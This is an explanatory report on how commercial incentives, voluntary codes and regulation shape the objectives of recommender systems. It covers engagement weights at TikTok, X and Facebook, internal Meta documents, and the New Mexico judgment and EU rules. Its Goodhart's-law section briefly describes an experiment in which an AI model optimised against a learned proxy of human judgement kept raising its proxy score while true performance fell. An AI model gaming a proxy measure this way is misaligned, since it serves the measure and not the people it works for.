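# What determines the goals of deployed automated decision systems: commercial incentives, ethics codes or regulation

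## What a system's goal is, and what could set it

An automated decision system is software that makes or strongly shapes decisions about people or what they see. Examples include systems that order the posts in a social media feed, estimate how long a patient will need care, screen job applicants, answer questions or drive cars. Engineers build each system around an objective, or goal, which is a quantity for the software to make as large or as small as it can. A route planner that minimises driving time may send a driver down different roads from one that minimises fuel.

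Somebody chooses that quantity, and people disagree about what drives the choice. The usual candidates are commercial incentives, voluntary codes and regulation. Commercial incentives are gains or losses of money that make one objective more attractive to a company than another. Voluntary codes are principles, commitments or usage rules that a company adopts without being legally required to. Regulation means binding rules and their enforcement by legislatures, agencies and courts, including court-supervised settlements. These three can affect different parts of a goal, so this report describes the parts first.

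### The parts of a goal

Designers can rarely measure what they care about, so they use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. A school that judges teachers by exam marks is using them as a proxy for learning, and some health care algorithms use cost as a proxy for illness. On social media the proxy is usually engagement, meaning any user behaviour a platform can count, such as clicks, comments, shares and time spent. This assumes that behaviour shows what users want, need or value. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) calls that assumption useful but imperfect, because clicks and views reflect fast, emotional reactions more than considered ones.

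When several outcomes matter, a weight sets how much each predicted outcome counts in the overall score. If the exam makes up 70% of a course mark and the essay 30%, those percentages are weights. A constraint is a limit the system must respect while it pursues its objective, as when a courier has to finish the round as early as possible without breaking the speed limit. A decision threshold is the score at which the software acts. A smoke alarm set to go off at a lower level of smoke will detect more fires but also give more false alarms.

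### From predictions to a ranking

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items shown to each user. On the large platforms it typically works by one formula:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability of each outcome)

The system scores every candidate post and puts the highest-scoring first. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) quotes a formula for this score from leaked TikTok documents. The formula adds up the chance of a like, the chance of a comment, the chance of a play and the expected playing time, each multiplied by its own weight.

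The probabilities in the formula are forecasts, which a platform can check against what users go on to do. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) calls the weights, by contrast, "a judgment made by the platform". Data alone cannot show that a comment is worth fifteen likes, because its worth depends on a purpose that someone has to choose. According to Milli and colleagues, employees usually set the weights by hand, drawing on A/B tests (trials of different product versions on different groups of users), surveys and their own judgement. Newer designs keep this arrangement. For example, the ranking method in *ReAlign* (2026), which is built on generative models, still computes an item's value as a weighted sum, with weights that "encode product-level preferences".

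Suppose a platform predicts, for each post, whether the user will like it, whether they will comment on it, and whether they would say in a survey that it was "worth my time".

| | Like | Comment | "Worth my time" | Score with weights 1, 15, 0 | Score with weights 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Post B | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.81 |

With the first set of weights, post A scores 0.10 × 1 + 0.05 × 15 + 0.30 × 0 = 0.85 and ranks first. Nearly all of that score comes from a one-in-twenty chance of a comment. With equal weights, post B ranks first by a wide margin. The predictions are the same in both cases, so a more accurate model would not settle which post belongs on top. Only the ratios between the weights matter, so doubling all three would not change the order.

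X, formerly Twitter, has published enough code to show the formula that a working product uses to score posts. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces a post through the version released in 2025. The software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, drops any older than 48 hours, and predicts 15 kinds of engagement for each of the rest. It then takes a weighted sum of the predictions and multiplies it by further factors. With the default settings, a reply from an account that the viewer does not follow keeps 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%, of its score. In the 2023 release, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a retweet 1 and a like 0.5, so a reply counted as much as 27 likes. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* notes that the 2023 formula also counted predicted negative feedback, such as a user marking a post "not interested",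 heavily against a post.

Large changes in weights do not always change the order of posts much, though. In August 2026 X published new weights that cut the figure for replies from 13.5 to 5.0. Li and Gao rebuilt X's ranking system, ran it on posts from the 2024 US election and found that the new weights left the order almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.995 (1 would mean an identical order). Posts A and B swap places because they are likely to draw very different mixes of reactions. Real posts that draw many replies probably draw many likes too, so changing the weights affects their order less.

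In the same simulation, changing the shape of the formula had more effect than changing its weights. Li and Gao tried 2,083 sets of weights, looking for one that would reduce the advantage of posts linking to low-credibility sites over posts linking to high-credibility ones, and about three quarters of them increased it. Adding a threshold that held back posts with few predicted replies and quotations worked better. Low-credibility posts then lost 5 to 8% of their share of exposure, depending on how high the threshold was.

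### Goodhart's law

A proxy that describes the world well can still fail once somebody starts to maximise it. The economist Charles Goodhart gave his name to this problem in 1975, after central banks had adopted certain monetary measures as targets and the measures stopped tracking inflation. The popular wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) points out that machine learning is prone to this problem by design, since training a model means optimising a measure as far as possible. YouTube was an early example. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, its recommendations favoured the videos people were most likely to click until 2012, and clickbait thumbnails became widespread. YouTube then switched to expected watch time,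 which is also a proxy.

How much harm comes from optimising a measure depends on the measure's errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) writes the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ the discrepancy. If the discrepancies follow a bell curve, Goodhart's law holds only very weakly. If extreme discrepancies are more common than extreme values of the goal, the items with the highest M score high mostly because of ξ, and among them a higher M goes with a lower G. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes a benign case, where maximising the proxy still helps, from a weak case, where it becomes useless, and a strong case, where it does damage. Experimental work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, summarised in *The Veto Variable* (2026), supports the strong case. They optimised an AI model against a learned imitation of human judgement, and its proxy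 score kept rising while its true performance peaked and then fell. A second, fixed model standing in for people judged the "true" performance, so applying the result to deployed products requires some caution.

### Four things that could set a goal

Commercial incentives could set a system's goal because companies need revenue, and revenue is associated with engagement. Edelson, in *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them*, compares feeds to vehicles: business models drive the designers' decisions, and the safest choice is sometimes not the most profitable one. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, links engagement to long-term user retention and treats it as important for the firm's main objectives. At X, a paid product once affected the ranking directly. Bekavac and Mayer found that the 2023 code multiplied the scores of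 authors with a blue check mark, which comes with a paid subscription, by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. The 2025 code no longer runs those multipliers, but the check mark is still an input to the ranking model, and nobody outside X can see how much it affects the ranking.

The practical argument for voluntary codes is that employees decide details such as how many likes a comment is worth, and a principle they accept could change a weight within days and in every country at once. A legislature is unlikely ever to specify such weights. Companies do profess such principles. Milli and colleagues note that TikTok has said it weights behaviours "based on their value to a user". Companies also sometimes do more than the law requires. X released its ranking code although the EU's Digital Services Act, which does not mention source code, did not require it to. However, a professed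 principle is weak evidence of conduct, and publishing code may cost a company far less than changing the weights in it.

Law can make a company do what it has said it cannot do. DiResta and Kramer (2026) write in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* that Meta argued for years that making its apps meaningfully safer would break them, but agreed to new features for teenagers when it faced the attorneys general of almost all the US states. A binding rule can also cover a company's rivals at the same time, so that no company loses users by moving first.

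A fourth possibility is that goals follow whatever is easy to measure. A platform may want advertising income, contented users or a healthier public debate, but none of these helps software decide which post to show one person at one moment. Engagement does, because it can be measured for every post in the feed. The Knight First Amendment Institute treats this as the main advantage of engagement as a target. Netflix came to rely more on what people watched than on how they rated it, since there are far more views than ratings. Researchers have also favored what is easy to measure. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) reports that much of the field worked more on predictive accuracy, which a competition scored, than on the user's overall experience.

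A low weight on surveys does not prove that a company put revenue ahead of its users. Milli and colleagues work out the best weights for a feed that serves only its users, in a model where nobody games the system. The best weight on a behaviour is proportional to how faithfully it indicates what the user values, divided by the variance of its prediction. A survey answer that is twice as faithful as a click, but whose prediction has four times the variance, should therefore get half the click's weight. Convenience seems a weaker explanation when a better measure is cheap and available and the company still declines to use it.

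### Five levels at which a force can act

Money, codes and law can each change a system at several depths.

1. Whether anyone uses the system at all. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one way of recommending content that does not rely on profiling, so for users who choose it the personalised ranking is off.
2. The target. YouTube's move from clicks to watch time replaced one quantity with another.
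3. The weights, as when X cut the value of a reply. Decision thresholds belong here as well, since moving one trades one kind of mistake against another.
4. The constraints. X's 48-hour rule removes an older post before scoring, however much engagement it would have drawn.
5. Only what the company discloses. The same EU law obliges platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language, and a platform can comply without altering any of them.

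The order is only a rough guide to depth. A tight constraint can change what people see more than new weights do. Disclosure can lead to deeper changes later if outsiders find something that a regulator or the company's customers will not accept. But a company can comply fully with a law at the fifth level without changing its target. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 over the design of its check mark, its advertising repository and researchers' access to data, and Bekavac and Mayer note that the decision did not concern ranking.

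### What would count as evidence

Evidence that a goal changed does not necessarily show why. Internal documents are the best evidence of the reasons because they record what people were considering at the time, but they mostly become public through leaks and lawsuits, which favour the embarrassing ones. Comparing a system before and after a law, a scandal or a new policy shows whether the system changed, but other possible causes usually arise in the same months. For example, the old and new values of X's reply weight are public, but they do not show why X changed it.

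A platform can isolate the effect of a single setting, such as a weight, by varying it between two groups of users. Outsiders can do something similar in simulation, as Li and Gao did. These experiments show how a weight affects a feed but provide much less evidence about why a company chose it.

Independent researchers often have only outside measurements, such as those from test accounts or scraped pages. Bekavac and Mayer stress that these can show how a system behaves but not why. They cite a 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits in which only one study had inspected source code. In the code X released in 2025, they counted 13 places where the running code depends on something that X left out. All 30 ranking weights had a default value of zero, with the real values stored elsewhere. The release also contained leftover 2023 code that the live product never calls, which could easily have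 misled a less careful reader. X published working weights in August 2026. Copying a link to a post now counts 40 times as much as a like, according to the Russian news article *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026). Outsiders still cannot confirm that the published code is the code that runs.

Changes that cost a company money are the most informative about what sets a system's goal. If a platform drops a profitable signal a month after a court order, but keeps it in countries where the order does not apply, the law is a good explanation. If it drops the signal everywhere, with no legal threat, and revenue falls as it had expected, a voluntary code becomes more plausible. When the safer setting also earns more, the change alone does not show whether the company acted on principle or for profit, and the evidence has to come from what the people who made the change wrote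 down.

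## How Facebook and Instagram feeds came to be ranked by predicted engagement

Outsiders know more about how Facebook chose its feed's goal than about almost any similar decision. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed internal documents to US regulators and Congress. More came out in 2026, when several US states took Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to trial. Much of the trial evidence concerns Instagram.

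### Why advertising rewards time and interaction

Users pay nothing for Facebook or Instagram. Meta sells their attention to advertisers, and advertising accounted for nearly all of its $86 billion revenue in 2020, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal report on the leaked documents (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021). People who scroll for longer pass more advertisements. Interaction earns money less directly. A comment, for example, gives Meta data for targeting advertisements and gives the person who wrote the post a reason to come back. Cooper and Arnao, of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, add that because platforms cannot raise prices for their users, they have a strong reason to design the product around what advertisers will pay for.

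People spend more time on Facebook and Instagram when their feeds are ranked by predicted engagement. *Bonsai* (2025), a paper on feeds that users design themselves, reports that when Meta tested feeds closer to chronological order in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Meta is still gaining from better ranking, and its outlook for the year, *2026* (2026), reports that ranking improvements in the last quarter of 2025 raised views of ordinary Facebook posts and videos by 7%. These figures don't measure revenue, but a company that sells attention would need a strong reason to accept a 20% drop in time spent.

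### The 2018 change to "meaningful social interactions"

By early 2018, Facebook already ranked posts partly by how many people reacted to them, commented on them or shared them. In *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018), Adam Mosseri, then head of Facebook's News Feed, announced that the system would also predict which posts would start conversations between people and move those up. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, gave well-being as the reason. Research suggested that passively watching video was worse for people than interacting with others, and Zuckerberg said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook.

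Another reason, according to internal memos, was that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, people had been posting less about their own lives for years, and staff feared that users might eventually leave. In a training video that Hagey and Horwitz describe, one employee cited both an "ethical duty" and the business risk: "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them."

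Facebook put together the first version of the new measure, which it called MSI, in just over a month. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report, describes how staff chose the weights. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. They also studied experiments that gave some posts a few extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write. The weights therefore partly reflected how well each reaction kept users producing material for the feed. The scale for early 2018 was:

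| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was significant if it had at least five different tokens (roughly, words). A message or reshare could also qualify if it had a photo or video. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. Hagey and Horwitz give a slightly different scale, with 30 points for an RSVP.

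Before any multiplier, a post with 100 likes and no comments scored 100 points, while one with 10 likes and four significant comments scored 130 (10 + 4 × 30). The scale did not distinguish friendly comments from insults.

The weights also did not match what users had told Facebook. Many survey respondents cared little about other people resharing their posts, because they saw a reshare as an exchange between the sharer and the sharer's friends. Facebook still weighted a reshare at least five times as heavily as a like.

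The change did little harm to Facebook's business. In tests from August 2018, time on the platform fell, but comments declined more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. Metz quotes a November 2019 research note that called MSI "beneficial for most metrics", including revenue and even the time people spent on their feeds.

Facebook retreated from the new goal where it did reduce use. In April 2018 it found that MSI was reducing daily use on Android phones in India, and by the end of September it was mixing more video into the feeds of 11 countries. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that MSI "was no longer an effective tactic for growing sessions" (visits to the app). That wording suggests that meaningful interaction was a means of increasing visits, since the team would have had less reason to judge it by visits if it had been the goal itself.

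### What staff found and what Facebook adjusted

By the summer of 2018, many users were telling Facebook in surveys that their feeds had got worse. That November, a researcher reported that posts linking to the publisher BuzzFeed drew more clicks when the comments were negative, and that the same was true of 13 other popular publishers and domains. In April 2019, two Facebook researchers passed on complaints from European political parties. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had raised the negative share of its posts from half to 80%.

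Some of these witnesses had their own reasons to blame the algorithm. BuzzFeed's traffic had dropped by 13% in the first half of 2018, and political parties may have wanted an excuse for attacking their opponents. Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. But Facebook's data scientists found, without relying on complaints, that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshares, which the new formula weighted heavily.

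The five points given to an angry emoji drew more public criticism than any other weight and were the subject of The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*. The Cato Institute objected that "love" also earned five points and that people used it about 25 to 30 times as often. The objection is fair, since Facebook had not singled out anger for a reward. But a rare reaction can still raise the ranking of the posts that provoke it, so the overall totals do not establish how much the weight affected political content.

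Staff proposed lowering the emoji weights in 2019, but Facebook dropped the idea at the last moment, according to The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*. In 2020 it cut the angry emoji's weight to 1.5 points and then to zero. The proposal for the final cut mentions a discussion with "Comms", apparently its communications department, about whether 0 or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable". So Facebook set at least one weight partly to protect its reputation, which none of the surveys or experiments had measured.

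Facebook was more reluctant when a fix threatened engagement. One part of the formula, "downstream MSI", promoted posts that people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on or share. In early tests, reducing it for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then proposed extending the change to other subjects. She wrote in a memo that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

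In another test, Facebook trained a model to predict which posts users would call "bad for the world" and moved those posts down the feed. According to a Times report quoted by The Information, people saw fewer objectionable posts but also opened Facebook less often.

Political pressure had more effect. Facebook began showing less political content and news after criticism of its role before the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) tracked reactions to news outlets and found two drops around the time of these changes, from an average of 1,793 to 1,185 and later from 845 to 520. When Meta effectively abandoned the policy, the average rose from 633 to 1,193. No US statute required Meta to adopt or abandon the policy.

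Meta has also moved away from its original justification for the 2018 change. Zuckerberg presented the change as a way to reduce passive video watching, but in its 2026 outlook, Meta listed double-digit growth in the time Americans spent watching video on Facebook among its successes.

### Evidence from the New Mexico trial

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023 over harm to children, and the case went to trial in 2026. In its *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), filed on August 6, the state's First Judicial District Court found that Meta's platforms had contributed to a public nuisance. The decision quotes internal documents on how Instagram kept teenagers coming back.

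A May 2020 presentation described approval and acceptance as "huge rewards for teens" and noted that teenagers' attraction to novelty and reward made them "very vulnerable". One of its graphics had arrows leading from "Fewer Notifications" to "Fewer Sessions" to "Less Time Spent". An August 2022 presentation reported that 18.3% of the teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed behaviour associated with problematic use, and that 7.4% used it at hours likely to cut into most people's sleep.

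A research presentation from June 2023 stated that "[t]een ranking is especially driven by engagement terms", the parts of the score that reward predicted engagement. This statement is damaging because the same presentation acknowledged that teenagers had worse experiences than adults with harmful content and conduct. But the statement does not give the weights or explain them. Meta may have decided to give engagement more weight for teenagers, or its other signals may have been weaker for them.

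A system that pursues engagement without a suitable constraint can recommend children to adults who seek to abuse them. In tests from June 2019, Meta found that Instagram recommended similar accounts, and photos of teenagers, to users who followed minors. Among the people it recommended to "groomers", adults who approach children for sexual purposes, 26% were teenagers. The judgment does not give the equivalent figure for ordinary adults for comparison. In October 2020 an employee wrote that one feature, People You May Know, was responsible for 80% of the connections between adults and minors that broke Meta's rules. Arturo Bejar, a former Meta engineering director, testified that the product is very good at connecting people with their interests, and that it works in the same way when the interest is "little girls".

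The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, an expert witness, told the court that Meta could have chosen other goals. It could have optimised for education, or given safety and well-being more weight in the ranking. It could have asked users more often what they value and relied less on their impulsive behaviour. It could also have measured value over the long run instead of through very short experiments, which Narayanan found to be common practice at Meta. The judge concluded that Meta had designed features to optimise engagement and that these features had harmed teenagers.

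### Meta's reply: safety also pays

In August 2026, the executive responsible for Instagram's algorithm told a Tennessee jury that Meta's efforts to protect children also protect its profits (Law360's *Instagram Algorithm Czar Tells Jury Safety Helps Profits*). Instagram's top data scientist testified that the company wants teenagers to have more sessions, not spend more time in the app, but admitted that their time had also been rising (Law360's *Instagram Wants Teen 'Sessions,' Not Time, Tenn. Jury Told*). That distinction is hard to reconcile with the 2020 graphic, which linked more sessions to more time. The case ended in a settlement that month (Hall 2026, *Internal Meta documents were at the center of Tennessee's historic social media*).

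Some of Facebook's own experiments support the ranking executive's view. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects them. The paper is based on a workshop of 26 specialists from online platforms and universities, and its authors include Meta employees. When Facebook sent people only the more relevant notifications, their time on the platform fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the comparison group. The pattern shown by the arrows on the 2020 graphic may therefore hold only in the short run.

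Facebook also showed some users a version of its feed with fewer "quality terms", the parts of the score that deal with problems such as clickbait. After a month these users were more active than others, with about 0.4% more posts and other items appearing on their screens, but after two years they were less active.

If quality is more profitable in the long run, the length of a company's tests affects what it builds. Most industry experiments last two weeks or less. The workshop's participants thought it rare for an effect to change direction later, and a Netflix analysis of 200 tests found that decisions made at two weeks would match those made at two months 95% of the time. But the participants named changes to content quality as one of the exceptions, and two months would have been too short to see the eventual results of Facebook's experiments. A company that wants long-term profit can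 still build a feed for short-term engagement, because that is what its tests measure. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) proposes that platforms exempt a group of users from design changes for at least 12 months and publish the combined results.

Long-term activity is a poor measure of safety, because a teenager who loses sleep to Instagram for two years still counts as a retained user. The executive's claim is more plausible for clickbait and needless notifications, which annoy people until they leave, than for habits that harm people while keeping them on the app.

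Meta can also point out that people value its apps. The New Mexico judge agreed that they provide "a valuable service", citing contact with friends and family, communities for marginalised people, and customers for small businesses. The same feed can provide value and cause harm, so evidence of one does not refute the other.

### Experiments with other objectives

Meta itself has begun to use some stated preferences. In January 2026 it described a model for Reels, Facebook's short videos, that learns from users' answers, on a five-point scale, to the survey question "How well does this video match your interests?" Meta (2026) wrote that optimising for users' own assessments can significantly improve relevance and quality. PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026) reports that retention improved too. However, the question is narrow,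 because a video can match someone's interests even when they would rather be asleep than watching it.

Outside researchers have worked with Meta employees on a broader version. WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* describes an experiment in which Facebook's ranking responds to volunteers' feedback over several months. Such work needs Meta's cooperation because outsiders cannot change the ranking on its servers.

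In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to rearrange feeds on users' own computers. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the ordinary feeds of Facebook, X and Reddit or to one of five alternatives, for up to six months around the 2024 US election. Some alternatives promoted posts that showed compassion or reasoning, and others added reliable news or posts likely to appeal to both parties.

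On average, the alternatives reduced the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, or roughly two and a half years' worth of the recent increase in the United States. The effect on the researchers' broader index of polarization was small, at 0.027 standard deviations. The researchers found no effect on well-being or news knowledge, and users reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations.

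Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes (about 22 seconds) a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that better social outcomes need not conflict with the engagement business model. The result for X supports this, but the result for Facebook suggests a small conflict. The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones, so the effects could be larger if the platforms themselves made the change.

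Other studies let users choose the values. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) re-ranked posts from X according to what 141 participants said they valued, and showed each person the result beside the normal ranking. *Alexandria* (2025) gave 257 X users ten minutes to adjust controls that re-ranked their feeds by values. These studies show that such controls can work on real feeds, but ten minutes is far too short to show whether people would keep using them or what they would cost a platform.

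Adding a well-meant feature to a recommender system without changing its objective can backfire. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a short-video platform that promoted clips of celebrities urging people to go to bed. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, probably because responses to the clips revealed that users liked celebrity videos and the system then recommended more of them. The increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended.

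### Would more competition change the goal?

Cooper and Arnao argue that feeds like these survive because users have few good alternatives. People stay where their friends are, even if they would prefer another design, and a new platform offers little until many people have joined. A dominant company can therefore let quality decline without losing many users. On this view, stronger competition would push platforms towards what users want on reflection.

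TikTok's success is hard to square with the explanation that weak competition led to engagement ranking. It broke into the market after 2020, and rivals responded by copying its highly engaging video feed. Teenagers in particular have plenty of alternatives. The New Mexico judgment cites a 2024 Pew survey in which 73% of US teenagers used YouTube every day and 57% used TikTok, compared with 50% for Instagram and 20% for Facebook. Cooper and Arnao reply that these companies all depend on advertising and so compete to hold attention. That is reasonable, but it makes the source of revenue, rather than weak competition, most of the explanation. More competition among companies that sell attention could make each of them less willing to give any up.

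Weak competition may still explain some of what happened. Facebook could keep a feed that many users thought had got worse, though the threat of people leaving influenced its decisions in 2017. The experiment on X also found changes that reduced hostility and increased use, which a platform under more competitive pressure might have discovered. Cooper and Arnao suggest, among other policies, requiring platforms to let their users communicate with people on other services. This would test the argument better than another competitor like TikTok, because people could choose a different feed without losing touch with their friends.

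## Two legal attempts to change the feeds: New Mexico and the European Union

Companies that compete for attention have little reason to be the first to give some of it up. The law can force them to, and two governments have recently tried. New Mexico sued Meta and asked a judge to order changes to its products. The European Union passed a general law, the Digital Services Act, which its executive, the European Commission, is now applying to TikTok and Meta. Both governments object to feeds built to hold attention, but neither has yet made a company change what its feed maximises.

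### What Meta must pay in New Mexico

The New Mexico case, *State ex rel. Torrez v. Meta Platforms*, went to trial in two phases. In the first, a jury decided whether Meta had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act, a consumer protection law, by misleading people about the risks of its platforms. The judge told the jurors to count the people under 18 in New Mexico who would not have used a platform if Meta had properly informed them of those risks. The jurors found 75,000 violations and chose the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, for a total of $375 million.

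That penalty was for what Meta told users and what it left out. In principle, Meta could avoid another one by describing the risks accurately, without changing its feed.

The second phase dealt with the effects of the platforms themselves. Judge Bryan Biedscheid, sitting without a jury, had to decide whether Meta had created a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that belongs to the whole community. New Mexico's First Judicial District Court cites earlier cases including disputes over a dance hall, a junkyard and a sewage plant. Meta's lawyers compared the company to a polluting factory to limit what the judge could order. They argued that a court can make a factory stop its emissions and repair the damage, but cannot close it or obstruct production. The judge accepted the comparison but still ruled against Meta. In this comparison, the platforms are the factory, posts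 and advertisements are its product, and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children are the pollution.

To repair the damage, the judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, with $420 million for treatment, $90 million for screening, and the rest for prevention, referrals and administration. The state's expert had proposed a 15-year programme, but the judge allowed five years, excluded funding for new hospitals or clinics, and reduced the sum further because other social media companies share the blame. The judge found no New Mexico precedent for such a fund and relied on cases from elsewhere, including one about lead paint in California.

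In a briefing for state legislators, the New Mexico Department of Justice adds the two sums and announces "$942 Million for New Mexico's Children", none of which pays for changes to the feed.

### What Meta must change

The judge also ordered changes to Instagram and Facebook for accounts in New Mexico, to last five years. The main ones for users under 18 are:

- Meta must limit them to 90 hours a month across the two apps.
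- It must hide like counts unless a parent agrees to show them.
- It must send no push notifications between 10 pm and 7 am, or between 8 am and 3 pm on school days. Messages from people the user is connected to and urgent alerts are exempt.
- It must not recommend their accounts to adults they are not connected to, or let those adults message them.
- It must prevent its AI chatbots from having romantic or sexualised conversations with them.

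The limit of 90 hours a month averages three hours a day, so it affects only heavy users. According to evidence at the trial, the top 1% of New Mexico teenagers on Facebook spend at least 290 minutes a day there, or about 145 hours a month. Those teenagers would lose more than a third of that time. A teenager who spends two hours a day on the apps would not be affected. Because the limit is monthly, a teenager could spend six hours a day on the apps for the first half of the month before reaching the limit.

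The rule on notifications applies to more people, and on a school day it covers 16 of 24 hours. Meta may still lose little from it in the long run, because in Facebook's own test, people who were sent fewer notifications eventually used Facebook more.

Meta itself proposed many of these measures. On addictive use, the judge wrote that the court was "in large measure, adopting Meta's proposals". Meta had also improved its protections for teenagers during the case, and it may not weaken the required protections during the five years unless the state or the court agrees. The order therefore makes some voluntary measures binding, which is useful because a company can abandon a voluntary measure once public attention fades. But a defendant is unlikely to propose anything that would seriously hurt its business.

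All the rules for minors depend on knowing who is a minor. The judge called age verification "the key" to making the platforms safe, but concluded that a federal law on children's privacy prevents a court from ordering Meta to collect data from children under 13, even to check their age. The judge therefore adopted Meta's own plan, while calling it "far from ideal or sufficient". Under the plan, Meta will improve the software that predicts users' ages, ask for proof of age from anyone the software flags as possibly under 13, and treat users as minors when it believes they are.

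### Why the judge left the algorithms alone

The judge thought that recommended connections between adults and adolescents did the most harm in cases of sexual exploitation, and that recommended posts could draw users into "rabbit holes", in which watching one kind of material brings more of it. Yet the judgment grants "no abatement relief relative to the design and implementation of Meta's algorithms". It also orders no changes to autoplay, which starts the next video automatically, or infinite scroll, which keeps adding posts to the feed.

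The ban on recommending children's accounts to unconnected adults constrains the recommender, but Meta still chooses its target and weights. The main remedy for rabbit holes is information, which leaves teenagers to notice the problem and fix it themselves. New users under 18 will see a screen every day for their first 30 days, and some of these screens may explain what a rabbit hole is and how to reset the algorithm.

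The judge found the state's requests "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable", which was one reason for leaving the algorithms alone. A court enforces an order by punishing breaches, so a company must be able to tell whether it is complying. An instruction to give well-being more weight would fail that test. An upper limit on the weight of predicted comments in teenagers' feeds might pass it, so a later plaintiff could meet the judge's objection by asking for something more exact. But an exact order can also be ineffective, as Li and Gao's simulation of X's new weights suggests.

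The judge was also reluctant to restrict Meta when its rivals were not parties to the case. The judge wrote that limits on autoplay, infinite scroll or recommendations could harm the viability of Meta's platforms, since the whole industry uses these features. It is reasonable to worry that teenagers could move to a similar feed on TikTok or YouTube, which would leave the state with little gain. The danger to Meta is less obvious, because the order covers only New Mexico, where Instagram had about 195,000 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in March 2024. Losing all of them would hardly affect Meta, although the risk would be greater if other states won the same order.

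The remaining objection comes from federal law and would be harder to avoid by redrafting. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of material someone else supplied. If a user posts a libel on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but generally not Meta. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the power of government, including courts, to restrict or compel speech. Deciding what to publish can count as speech, as when a newspaper editor lays out a front page.

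Meta argued that Section 230 protected it from the whole nuisance claim. The judge disagreed because the state objected to the design of Meta's platforms, not to particular posts. Other courts have made the same distinction. One allowed a lawsuit against Snapchat over a filter that recorded users' speed and allegedly encouraged them to drive dangerously fast.

This distinction was enough to make Meta liable, but it did not support every remedy. The judge reasoned that notifications and like counts have little to do with the content of posts. A ranking algorithm determines which posts people see, so an order to rank posts differently would change how Meta presents other people's speech. The judge concluded that such an order would "likely violate the First Amendment and Section 230".

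"Likely" is a fair word because the law is unsettled. One of the cases the judge relied on, *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), concerned a ten-year-old who died after TikTok recommended a "Blackout Challenge" video. The appeals court held that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression, so Section 230, which covers only other people's speech, did not protect the company from certain claims. But the First Amendment protects a company's own expression, so the argument that weakens a Section 230 defence strengthens a First Amendment one.

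The US Supreme Court has not settled the matter either. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it said that a platform expresses itself when it applies its own standards to decide what a feed contains. It expressly did not decide whether the same is true of feeds that respond only to how users behave. Ranking by predicted engagement is close to such a feed, although Meta also removes and demotes posts under its own rules.

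California has tried to regulate feeds by statute, which avoids singling out one company. Its 2024 law on addictive feeds, SB 976, bars platforms from showing minors feeds based on their personal data unless a parent consents. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta, challenged the law under the First Amendment. In September 2025 a federal appeals court declined to block the main rules on feeds, partly because whether a feed is expressive depends on how each company's algorithm works. The court blocked a rule that hid like counts from minors by default, which it treated as a restriction on content. The litigation continued into 2026.

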